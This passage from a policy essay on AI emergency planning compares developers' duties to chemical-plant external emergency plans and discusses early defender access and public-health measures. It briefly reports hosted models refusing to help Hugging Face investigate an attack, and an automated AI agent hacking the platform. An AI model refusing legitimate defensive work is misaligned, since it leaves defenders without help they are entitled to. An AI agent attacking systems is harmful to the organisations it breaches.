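Drills can also reveal mistakes that nobody would notice in a written plan. Hugging Face learned only during its investigation that hosted models would refuse to help, and it switched to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. A drill with realistic attack data would have exposed the refusals before the company needed help.

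### Protection without a warning zone

Planners can often work out what an AI model's likely victims have in common, even though they can't mark out a danger zone around the model. In a cyberattack, the victims may use the same software or supplier. The software's maker has at least a partial list of customers, and a national response team knows which hospitals and power companies to call first. They can then warn organisations that use the software, wherever they are.

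Something like this happened informally after the Hugging Face attack. On July 21, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, passed on the company's disclosure in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Six days later, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for security chiefs whose companies run AI agents. The post-mortem came two weeks after the attack ended, so it was useful mainly for preventing future attacks.

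Likely targets are better off if they can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Early access for vetted defenders gives them time to do this, and so does the lag before open-weight models catch up. Suppose that a new hosted model can find a certain flaw in the systems of 10,000 organisations, and that half of those still exposed fix it each month. After four months, the short end of AISI's estimated lag in hacking ability, the number still exposed is

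10,000 × 0.5^4 = 625.

After seven months, the long end of the estimate, it is about 78. Real repairs slow down towards the end because the remaining organisations tend to have old equipment or no security staff. An emergency plan could direct public help to them, since a small clinic can't benefit from early access to a model if nobody there knows how to use it.

Early access should also include help during an attack. Hugging Face's AI tools reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, but only after the company found a model that would do the work. An emergency plan could list the hospitals, utilities and response teams that developers should approve for this help in advance.

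Most of the protection against biological misuse comes from public health. Laboratories can test sewage or patients for unusual germs, hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, and building owners can improve ventilation. These measures work whether the attacker used a hosted model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

Early detection is especially valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, one case becomes 8 after 15 days and 64 after 30. Detecting the outbreak on day 15 instead of day 30 would leave one-eighth as many cases to trace and treat. This assumes that growth is steady and that officials act as soon as the outbreak is detected, which they may hesitate to do when only eight people are ill.

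Cleaner air and good protective masks are more reliable than preparations for a particular germ because they depend less on guessing which germ an attacker will use. An attacker might choose or design one that existing vaccines don't cover. Cleaner air and masks also reduce ordinary illness, so the money spent on them is not wasted if an attack never comes.

### The developer's part in an external plan

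A chemical company doesn't run the fire service, but it has to give the authority the information for the external emergency plan. Similarly, an AI company should not run hospitals, protect power grids or detect epidemics, but its safety plan should include the information that those services need, even if the company knows nothing about running them.

An AI developer could have a similar duty. It would tell emergency planners in general terms what a new model might help an attacker do, how much sooner defenders may need to act than they expected, and how officials can recognise the model's involvement. It would also provide a 24-hour emergency number, state how quickly it can shut off access, and take part in drills. Health agencies, utilities and cybersecurity teams would decide how to use the information.

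New York already divides the cost of administering its RAISE Act among large developers. A legislature could also charge them for emergency planning, so that taxpayers would not bear all the cost of preparing for harm from a private company's product.

The chemical precedent is harder to apply across borders. Authorities near a chlorine tank can plan for the people around it, but an AI company in San Francisco may have to help authorities in Canberra or Paris. Seveso III requires a country to share information with neighbours that an accident on its territory could affect. For AI, that would include almost every country with an internet connection, and some governments might plan attacks using a warning about what a model can do. Developers could give most countries a general description of what to protect and reserve technical details for response teams they trust.

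The timing of this duty should depend on how the developer plans to supply the model. If the developer hosts the model, it can update the authorities as it learns from its logs. Before an open release, it should give planners the results of its worst-case tests early enough for them to act.
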